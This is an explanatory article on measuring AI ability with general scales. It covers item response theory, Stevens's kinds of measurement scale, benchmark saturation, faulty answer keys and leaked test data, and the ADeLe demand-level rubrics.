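# General ability scales for AI systems, and whether ratio measurement avoids benchmark saturation

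## Benchmark scores, ability and the kinds of measurement scale

A general ability scale for AI systems measures a system's ability as a position on a scale of task difficulty that is fixed in advance. It is meant to supplement or replace the usual method of comparison, which gives every system the same test and reports the percentage of questions each answers correctly. The approach draws on psychological testing for the idea of an ability separate from any one test score, and on measurement theory for a classification of scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. Researchers who propose such scales often describe them as ratio scales, like those for length and weight, and say that they do not saturate as systems improve.

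AI systems are usually tested with benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a set of tasks for comparing the performance of several systems. Each question or problem in a benchmark is called an item. In Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which covers many academic subjects, the items are multiple-choice questions. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, requires the system to submit a Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the score, called accuracy, is the percentage of items answered correctly. Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on benchmarks, thinks these "standardized tests" for AI are fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's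 *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### What a percentage depends on

A hypothetical system, A, solves 82% of the easy items in a subject and 18% of the hard ones. On a benchmark of 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, it will get about 69 right (0.82 × 80 + 0.18 × 20). On a benchmark of 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, it will get about 31 right. A second system, B, is less reliable than A on easy items and better on hard ones.

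| | Easy items | Hard items | Benchmark of 80 easy, 20 hard | Benchmark of 20 easy, 80 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 82% | 18% | 69% | 31% |
| System B | 70% | 40% | 64% | 46% |

A leads on the mostly easy benchmark and B on the mostly hard one, so which system is better depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Aggregate scores, as Zhou and colleagues put it, "are a function of the benchmark and the AI system". Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model developed in China that scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Nobody can tell from that score how likely the model is to solve a particular problem from the same examination, even a very easy one, and the score is also a poor guide to its performance on other mathematics benchmarks.

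Comparisons with people have the same problem. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) collect contradictory results in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts average about 70%, and leading models had reached 85 to 88%. Yet in an evaluation of AI agents, the best reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. They argue that the contradiction comes partly from the mixture of tasks in each benchmark and partly from which people the evaluators happened to recruit.

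Averaging also discards information within a single benchmark. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy treats all questions equally, so a question that nearly every model solves counts as much as one that sharply separates the models.

### Difficulty, ability and the logistic curve

Psychological testing deals with this by splitting the score into the difficulty of an item and the ability of whoever attempts it, and placing both on the same numerical scale. The probability of success rises from near zero when ability is far below difficulty to near one when it is far above. The usual formula for converting the gap into a probability uses odds.

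The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, a chance of 50% gives odds of 1, and a chance of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The natural logarithms of these odds, the log-odds, are 1.39, 0 and −1.39. Unlike percentages, log-odds grow without limit as the chance of success approaches 100%. The same gain in percentage points also adds more to the log-odds near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40.

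The logistic model assumes that log-odds are proportional to the gap between ability and difficulty:

log-odds = a × (ability − difficulty)

Solving for the chance of success, P, gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Plotted against ability, P follows an S-shaped curve, and a sets its steepness. When ability equals difficulty the exponent is zero and P is exactly one half, whatever the value of a. Zhou and colleagues build their definition of ability on that midpoint: a system's ability is the level of the items on which it has a 0.5 chance of being correct.

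System A's success rates on easy and hard items fit an ability of 3 and a steepness of 1.5. On an item of difficulty 2, the gap is 1 and the log-odds are 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is 0.223, P is 1/1.223, or 82%. On an item of difficulty 4, the log-odds are −1.5 and P is 18%. The same ability and steepness therefore account for both of A's benchmark scores, 69% and 31%. B's rates fit the same formula with an ability of about 3.4 and a steepness of about 0.63. B has a flatter curve and fails more of the easy items than A, but it solves more of the hard ones. If only ability were reported, B would rank above A, and readers would not see that A is the safer choice for easy work.

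In this example the steepness is a property of the system. In item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate difficulty and ability together from the answers of many test-takers, it is usually a property of the item and is called discrimination. An item with high discrimination sharply separates systems just below its difficulty from systems just above it. The two-parameter logistic model gives every item a difficulty and a discrimination. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that this model makes a strong assumption, that a system with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. A and B violate this assumption because each does better than the other on some items. The paper adds a distance between each system and each item, with a shorter distance meaning a better chance of success,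 so that systems can differ in which items suit them. Zhou and colleagues instead give each system a separate ability for each of 18 kinds of demand.

The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives all items the same steepness. When two systems attempt the same item, the difference between their log-odds of success therefore depends only on their abilities, because the item's difficulty cancels. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this property to compare one model's performance in different languages. If translating a question leaves its difficulty unchanged, as the paper assumes, a gap in log-odds between two languages is a gap in ability, however hard the question is.

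How much an ability estimate adds to a percentage depends on which of these models one uses. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of two language models with the same accuracy, 0.833, but ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6, because they succeeded on different items. Under the Rasch model, two systems that take the same test and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, however hard the items they solved. The estimates can differ only if some items carry more weight than others, as they do when discriminations differ. Ranking by estimated ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of the study's language models more than ten places on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also adjusts the choice of items to the language model under test.

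Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the logistic formula, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving *a* also leaves them unchanged. An ability of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and "twice the ability" has none unless something outside the formula fixes the zero.

### Stevens's four kinds of scale

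Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate, its members could not agree even on what measurement is. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which defined measurement, in the broadest sense, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the kinds differ in which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

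| Kind of scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | What it allows one to say | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one exchange of labels | These two are the same, or different | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | This is more than that | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | This difference is equal to that one, or twice as large | Celsius, Fahrenheit, calendar dates |
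| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | This amount is twice that one | Length, weight, kelvin |

Each kind allows everything that the kinds above it in the table allow. The fewer changes a scale tolerates, the more its numbers mean.

Stevens conceded that a nominal scale barely counts as measurement, and it supports little beyond counting the cases in each class. An ordinal scale is more useful but easier to misuse, because it gives an order without making the steps equal. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, but the scratch test does not show that the step from 9 to 10 equals the step from 1 to 2. Averages on such a scale can mislead. Suppose system A reaches levels 1 and 5 on two tasks, and system B reaches levels 2 and 3. A averages 3 and B averages 2.5. If the levels are only ordinal, relabeling 2, 3 and 5 as 4, 5 and 6 is equally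 valid because it preserves the order, but A then averages 3.5 and B averages 4.5, which puts B ahead. Stevens did not want to ban such averages, because they often lead to fruitful results in practice, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal.

An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, adds the ability to compare differences. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees and warming it from 20 to 30 are equal changes, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios, however, change with the conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of objects at 60 and 30 degrees Celsius. Calling one twice as hot as the other would be a mistake, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at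 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of 1.63. The meaningful ratio is 1.10, from the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero and puts the objects at about 333 and 303.

The ratio of two lengths is the same in any unit. A two-metre pole is twice as long as a one-metre pole, and it is still twice as long in inches (78.7 against 39.4), because converting metres to inches multiplies both lengths by the same number. A ratio scale requires procedures for establishing equality, order, equal intervals and equal ratios, and it always implies an absolute zero. That zero doesn't have to be reachable; Stevens mentions absolute temperature as a case where it may never occur.

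Campbell and Stevens disagreed about what kind of procedure measurement requires. Norman Campbell, a physicist on the British committee, held that fundamental measurement needs a physical counterpart of addition, such as laying rods end to end, and that sensations have none. Stevens thought this too strict, and counted the loudness scale as a ratio scale because listeners could judge the ratio of one tone's loudness to another's. An AI system's abilities cannot be laid end to end either, so anyone who claims a ratio scale for them has to accept Stevens's looser requirement or justify the scale another way. Scientists and philosophers generally approved of Stevens's classification of scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Statisticians were less satisfied with it, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object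 to using it as a guide for designing statistical software.

The kind of scale depends on the measuring procedure as well as the thing measured. The scratch test puts hardness on an ordinal scale, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow ratio scales of hardness. Similarly, earlier tests of AI ability gave only a ranking, but a different procedure might still give a more informative scale.

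Stevens offered a final test for doubtful cases. Multiplying by a constant only changes the unit, so it is always harmless. If one can also add a constant and the scale still serves its purpose, that is "proof positive" that it is not a ratio scale. If squaring the numbers does no harm either, it is not even an interval scale. By this test the logistic formula on its own yields an interval scale at best, because adding 100 to everything changed nothing. Psychologists have mostly worked without a true zero. Stevens's explanation was that the amount of an attribute such as intelligence that people have is usually large compared with the differences between them, so no one needs to define zero intelligence. AI systems are more spread out. The fifteen language models that Zhou and colleagues tested ranged from 10% to 84% correct, and for such a group the bottom of the scale may matter in practice.

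Percentage correct is a ratio scale when it counts right answers, since 80 right answers are twice as many as 40 and a score of zero means none. As a measure of ability, it can at most rank systems, and that ranking can reverse on another benchmark, as it did for systems A and B. Percentage correct also has a ceiling. According to the tracking site LLM Reference, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on 29 September 2026 in Epoch AI's run of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so no later system can score higher there, even if it is much more able. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates strong systems because nearly all of them score close to its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues, 2026) reports saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined. Zhou and colleagues say that their scales, which start at zero and have no upper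 limit, do not saturate, and Romero and colleagues describe those scales as ratio scales in Stevens's sense. These claims raise the question of whether a higher kind of scale would prevent saturation.

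## What benchmark saturation is

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which systems take it. Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best systems' scores are so close that chance alone could explain the differences, and are also near the highest possible score. If the scores are this close but well below the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. The best systems then still have many items to solve, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

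The definition deliberately leaves out human performance, since models can pass the human level on a benchmark and still differ clearly from one another. It also sets no fixed score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a cruder rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 benchmarks were saturated and 25 were not. The rule is easy to apply, but it would count a benchmark as saturated even if three leading systems scored 80%, 87% and 95%, which still separates them well.

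A benchmark may be able to settle a comparison between methods on one model but not on another. *SimGuide* (2026) compares ways of giving an AI agent a record of its user's preferences, and makes the same five comparisons on each of three language models. Its benchmark settled all five on Llama 3.3 70B, three on GPT-4o and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model.

### How much information is left near the ceiling

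An item is most informative when success and failure are equally likely. If a system is almost certain to succeed, one more success adds very little. In the logistic model with a steepness of 1, the information from one item is p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success. That comes to 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, about 25 times less. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For 500 items of equal difficulty:

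| Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.2 points | 0.09 log-odds units |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.3 points | 0.15 log-odds units |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.44 points | 0.45 log-odds units |

A score of 99% has a smaller standard error than a score of 50%, because it would vary less if the system took a similar test again. But the ability estimated from it has a larger standard error, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at 99% and a tiny change in the score corresponds to a large change in ability. The error of the ability is the error of the score divided by the slope of the curve, which is p(1 − p) at a score of p. With 500 items, the error of the ability is 0.0224/0.25 = 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.00445/0.0099 = 0.45 at 99%. A benchmark would need about 12,600 items to measure a system that succeeds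 99% of the time as precisely as 500 items measure one that succeeds half the time.

A perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A system that solves all 500 items on a benchmark probably has a failure rate below 0.6%, which puts its ability at least 5.1 log-odds units above the difficulty of the items, but the result sets no upper limit on its ability.

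Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and the easy ones stop distinguishing between systems first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of items that still separate systems shrinks as models improve, so a benchmark can effectively become a much smaller test. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) had to discard 1,685 of about 21,000 items before their analysis because every generative model gave the same answer. For most of these items, that answer was correct.

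### Three kinds of saturation, and leaked answers

People use the word "saturated" for at least three situations, and each needs a different repair.

In the simplest case, the best systems solve every item on the benchmark because none is hard enough for them. Fixing this requires harder items, since more items of the same difficulty would hardly help.

In other cases the best systems still fail some items, at different rates, but their scores all fall within the last few points of the scale. Suppose two systems have abilities 4 and 5 log-odds units above the difficulty of the items. Their chances of success on each item are 98.2% and 99.3%, so on 500 items they will get about 491 and 497 right. That gap is 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Between systems at 50% and 73%, the same difference in ability would produce a gap of 116 items, nearly eight standard errors. The small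 gap can matter in use, because the weaker system fails 2.7 times as often as the stronger one. A longer test of the same kind would detect the difference.

The third situation is a false ceiling. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and systems clustered just below that score may seem to have stopped improving. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and reports errors in 57% of the virology questions sampled. The ceiling may not be exactly 6.49 points below 100%, because a system may happen to choose the keyed answer to an unclear question. Grading software can also lower the ceiling. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

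Only some of the remaining errors come from faults in the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined fifteen older benchmarks that researchers had largely stopped using. They gave the questions to several leading models, inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, then corrected wrong answers and removed badly written questions. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the rest were real. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, "it got full of ink", and the model must say what "it" was. Most of the models failed, including o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. So a false ceiling and squeezed differences can occur together, and the false ceiling makes the real failures easy to overlook. The method undercounts faults,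 because it misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key.

Land and Bikel instead use statistics to look for wrong answer keys. They give each item's logistic curve an upper limit, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. The limit is close to 1 for a sound item, even a very hard one, but it can be close to 0 for a mislabeled item, because models become less likely to match a wrong key as they get stronger. Using results from 114 models, they ranked items by how much better a limit of 0 fits the answers than a limit of 1. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% were mislabeled according to reference judgments that a strong language model compiled. A low limit on its own is weaker evidence, since it can also mean that the item is too hard for even the best models tested.

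Leaked test data is a separate problem from saturation, which hides differences in ability. If a model has seen the items or their answers in training, its score rises without a matching rise in ability. A leak can therefore create score differences unrelated to ability, even on a benchmark that is far from saturated. Wrong answer keys can help detect leaks, because a capable model has little reason to reproduce them. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) that agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. They suspect either leaked data or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

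SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, had faulty tasks that limited scores and leaked solutions that inflated them. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One task required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if no system could solve them fairly, the ceiling would be near 84%, only about three points above the best score. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some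 tasks. Near such a ceiling, a gain of a few points may come from better memory of the test. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues made the most systematic count so far. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks, mainly ones that appeared in at least five reports from major AI developers, and recorded 14 properties for each, such as its age, its size, its languages and who wrote the questions. For each benchmark they took the best score and the fifth-best score and divided the difference by its standard error, which gives a ratio R. Their saturation index is

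S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five systems have equal scores, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

The figure of "nearly half" depends on how the formula counts items. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of items, as if a 500-item test had about 22. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. With 22 items, the standard error of that difference is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92 (very high). With all 500 items, the standard error is 0.72 points, R is 1.40 and the index is 0.14 (low). When the researchers used the full number of items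 across their whole sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The order from most to least saturated changed little, so their ranking of benchmarks is more dependable than their count of saturated ones.

The index also checks only the first half of their definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top systems are always near it. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its leading scores were around 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation, so the 29 benchmarks include some that still had plenty left to solve.

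Their findings on what delays saturation went against some common advice. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no difference either, and that comparison used two large groups of benchmarks (31 and 28) of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable than English ones, but they were on average 16 months newer and so had had less time to saturate.

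Expert curation seemed to reduce saturation. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated the best models after years of use. The groups also differ in age, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

The two most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its size. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this simple trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation indices. This follows partly from the formula, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same spread of scores. Making a benchmark larger is still sensible when the differences between systems' scores are small, but it is much less useful when the best systems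 can solve every item.

### What a harder replacement costs

Researchers usually respond to saturation by building a harder benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues describe a cycle in which a new benchmark starts with scores below 50%, scores rise until they level off at around 90 to 95%, and the field moves on. To make the next benchmark last longer, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on it at the start. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, would go further and write questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero.

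Making a new benchmark very hard delays saturation, but it also makes the scores harder to link to those from older benchmarks. The information formula is symmetrical, so a system that succeeds on 1% of items is as hard to measure as one that succeeds on 99%. To put old and new scores on one scale, researchers need systems that have taken both benchmarks, preferably with middling scores on each. Suppose each benchmark has 500 items and only one system has taken both. If it scores 80% on the old one and 20% on the new one, the standard error of the estimated gap in difficulty is 0.16 log-odds units. If it scores 99% and 1%, the standard error is 0.64, four times as large. Older systems will often score zero on the new benchmark, which shows only that their ability is below some level.

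Developers can also make models harder to compare by no longer running the old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compares Indian language models with the international leaders. The Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores on either. A missing score does not prove that a benchmark is saturated, since a developer may omit it because of cost or an unflattering result.

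Even correcting a benchmark's errors means that its new scores are not directly comparable with its old ones. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level academic questions. Such revisions can change scores substantially. For example, a system that fails 25 mislabeled items and 10 correctly labeled ones on a 500-item benchmark scores 93.0%. Removing the 25 mislabeled items raises its score to 97.9% with the same answers, which someone comparing the two scores could mistake for progress.

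### Estimating ability from solved items

A saturated benchmark may still provide useful information if evaluators look beyond the scores. Two systems that both solve an item may solve it differently, and a transcript of their work, including their reasoning and any use of software tools, contains much more information than the mark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether such transcripts can predict how systems will do on harder items.

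The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier group all solved it. They measured every model's true ability on the remaining, harder items. The researchers gave the prediction methods only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items and the measured abilities of the earlier models. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

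The paper compares four methods. One counts simple features of each transcript, such as its length and how often it expresses doubt. Another converts each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fits a predictive model to them. In absolute scoring, a language model rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, a language model compares two correct solutions to the same item and predicts which came from the more capable system. The baseline uses only the saturated scores, so it assigns every new model the average ability of the earlier group.

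| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Text features | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3, and the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability. The other methods did not reliably beat the baseline on the paper's main statistical test, which also accounts for each prediction's uncertainty.

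The 5.3-fold figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The baseline assumes no progress from one half-year to the next, so even a crude forecast that newer models are better might have beaten the baseline. Some of the newer models also failed items that counted as saturated. When the researchers kept only items that all the earlier and newer models had solved, the method's error was about half the baseline's. The advantage disappeared in science. The evidence is strongest for coding and cybersecurity, where a solution takes many steps and gives a judge more to compare.

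It is also unclear what the judges respond to. In one example, two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the one that wrote out a derivation, without noticing a mistake in it. The preferred model was the more capable one, but a judge that rewards visible effort could underrate a model that explains less or overrate one that pads its answers.

The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the sample. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for the three models of the older type and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose abilities the method underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar text was at most part of the problem.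 Over all eight models, pairwise judging did slightly worse than the baseline.

Errors also grow as the comparison models get older. For science predictions about models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with comparison models from late 2025 and 10.39 with models from 2023. Accurate predictions therefore require recent comparison models whose abilities have been measured on items still hard enough to separate them.

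## Fixed demand levels: how a task is placed on a general scale

On a fixed scale, each task gets its level by comparison with written descriptions of what tasks at each level require. The level doesn't depend on which AI systems exist at the time, whereas estimates based on comparing systems with one another must be redone whenever much stronger systems appear. The main example is Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Each item has a demand level from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales.

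### From a list of capabilities to 18 scales

The choice of scales goes back to José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who co-wrote ADeLe. In 2017 he proposed "ability-oriented" evaluation, which estimates the abilities behind a system's results instead of its performance on one task. In 2019 he and Karina Vold drew up a list of 14 general capabilities from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. The categories had to make sense for both people and machines. Some common measures in human testing, such as processing speed, are not very informative about machines.

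Tolan and colleagues (2021) wrote a rubric, or scoring guide, for each of the 14 capabilities to study how AI might affect jobs. Their rubrics recorded only whether a task needs a capability. Zhou and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no answer with levels. They kept seven broad capabilities that apply to text, dropped others such as auditory processing, and divided three of the seven into narrower ones. Comprehension and expression became separate scales, for example, because some tasks require careful reading but almost no writing. This gave 11 scales, called "primordial" in the preprint and "elemental" in the *Nature* version. The team then added five scales for knowledge and two for "extraneous" features, which can make an item harder without requiring more of any capability.

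| Group | Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Elemental | Attention and scan | Finding particular elements among distractors |
| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text and other meaningful content |
| | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, induction, analogy |
| | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task |
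| | Critical thinking | Monitoring and regulating one's own reasoning |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Judging what one does and does not know |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions |
| | Logical reasoning | Deducing conclusions from rules and premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Relations and interactions between objects |
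| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering, business |
| | Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up |
| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science |
| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology |
| | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, philosophy |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely the item is to have appeared before |
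| | Volume | Logarithm of the time a competent person needs |

The two extraneous scales, atypicality and volume, address common ways a benchmark can mislead. If a task has low atypicality, a model may have succeeded at it from memory. Volume helps explain failures. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten answers are right, are harder than a single addition, but each one requires the same quantitative reasoning.

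Items also differ in how easy they are to guess. Zhou and colleagues record this as unguessability, the percentage chance that a random guess or an obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. A four-option question has an unguessability of 75%, and a good open-ended question is close to 100%. Unguessability is not one of the 18 demands, because a system cannot have more or less ability at it.

Two pairs of the 18 scales correlate above 0.8 across the whole set of items, and both pairs include the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks they drew on, which rarely isolate one capability, and argue that someone could still write items that are high on one scale of a pair and low on the other.

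### One rubric, level by level

Each rubric begins with a general definition and then describes six levels, usually with three example items per level. These examples, called anchors, show a rater what the description means in practice. The rubric for quantitative reasoning is as follows.

| Level | Requirement | One of the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No reasoning about quantities | Name the capital of Japan |
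| 1, very low | Counting or basic comparison | Who has more apples, someone with 7 or someone with 5? |
| 2, low | Simple operations | Find the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount |
| 3, intermediate | Non-trivial principles, with some quantities left to infer | How long do 100 bacteria that double every 30 minutes take to reach 10,000? |
| 4, high | Advanced mathematical concepts | Solve a second-order differential equation and analyse the stability of its solutions |
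| 5+, very high | Expert insight and abstract representations | Design a drug trial that accounts for many confounding variables |

The descriptions rely heavily on words such as "relatively simple" and "moderately complex", so much of the precision has to come from the anchors. Another anchor for level 1 is a request to design a molecule from a chemical description. Most people would find this difficult, but it involves hardly any arithmetic, so raters learn from it to ignore every kind of difficulty except the one they are rating.

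The top of the scale is less clear. All three anchors for level 5+ are open-ended projects, while ADeLe includes only items with answers a grader can check. Someone rating an olympiad problem has to decide whether it demands as much quantitative reasoning as a drug trial. The label 5+ also covers everything from 5 upwards, so the current rubrics do not distinguish a level 6 from a level 8, even though the scales have no upper limit in principle.

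An item can have very different levels on different scales. For example, one geometry problem takes a convex polygon with 2,019 corners, cuts it along every diagonal that joins a corner to the third one after it, and asks for the smallest possible number of pieces. The problem is an anchor for level 5+ in logical reasoning but level 1 in spatio-physical reasoning. The spatial rubric counts only the spatial reasoning that a solution requires, and a solver can work out the number of pieces without picturing the polygon.

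An item's demand profile is its level on each of the 18 scales. For a medical question about a 58-year-old man, the profile includes 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, 4 for knowledge of natural sciences, 3 for comprehension and for logical reasoning, and 2 for quantitative reasoning. The question is at level 0 on five scales, including spatial reasoning and mind modelling. If a system fails the question, a lack of medical knowledge is the first explanation to consider.

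### The tenfold rule

To make a level 4 in logic comparable with a level 4 in history, Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to how rare success would be among people. They started with the knowledge scales, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics on educational attainment, and allowing for specialisation, they judged that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, which is one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They then used the same rule of thumb for all the scales.

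The preprint also defines an item's level more exactly, as the number l for which a random group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of containing someone who answers correctly. It specifies the highest such number, but a larger group always has a better chance, so the definition works only with the lowest.

Suppose 10% of people can solve an item. The chance that ten people all fail is 0.9^10, or 35%, so a group of ten contains a solver only 65% of the time. For a group of 100 the chance that everyone fails is 0.9^100, about 0.003%. The item is therefore at level 2. The same calculation gives a range of success rates for each level:

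| Level | Size of group | Share of people who can solve the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

From level 2 upwards the two versions agree, because one person in 10^(l−1) falls near the middle of each range.

The researchers used the rule as a guide when they wrote the rubrics, but nobody tested the items on groups of 100,000 people, and the anchors don't always fit the rule. For example, calculating a 20% discount on a $50 shirt is at level 2, where at most about a quarter of people should succeed, but surely more adults than that can do it. The definition also doesn't specify whether "people" means adults, students or everyone alive.

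The rule is also hard to apply to real items, because each item has 18 levels but only one success rate among people. The medical question's applied science level implies that one person in 10,000 could solve it, while its spatial reasoning level implies that almost everyone could, and both cannot be true. The rule therefore has to refer to an imaginary item that makes only one demand. Such items hardly exist, so even a large trial with human test-takers would not directly test most of the levels.

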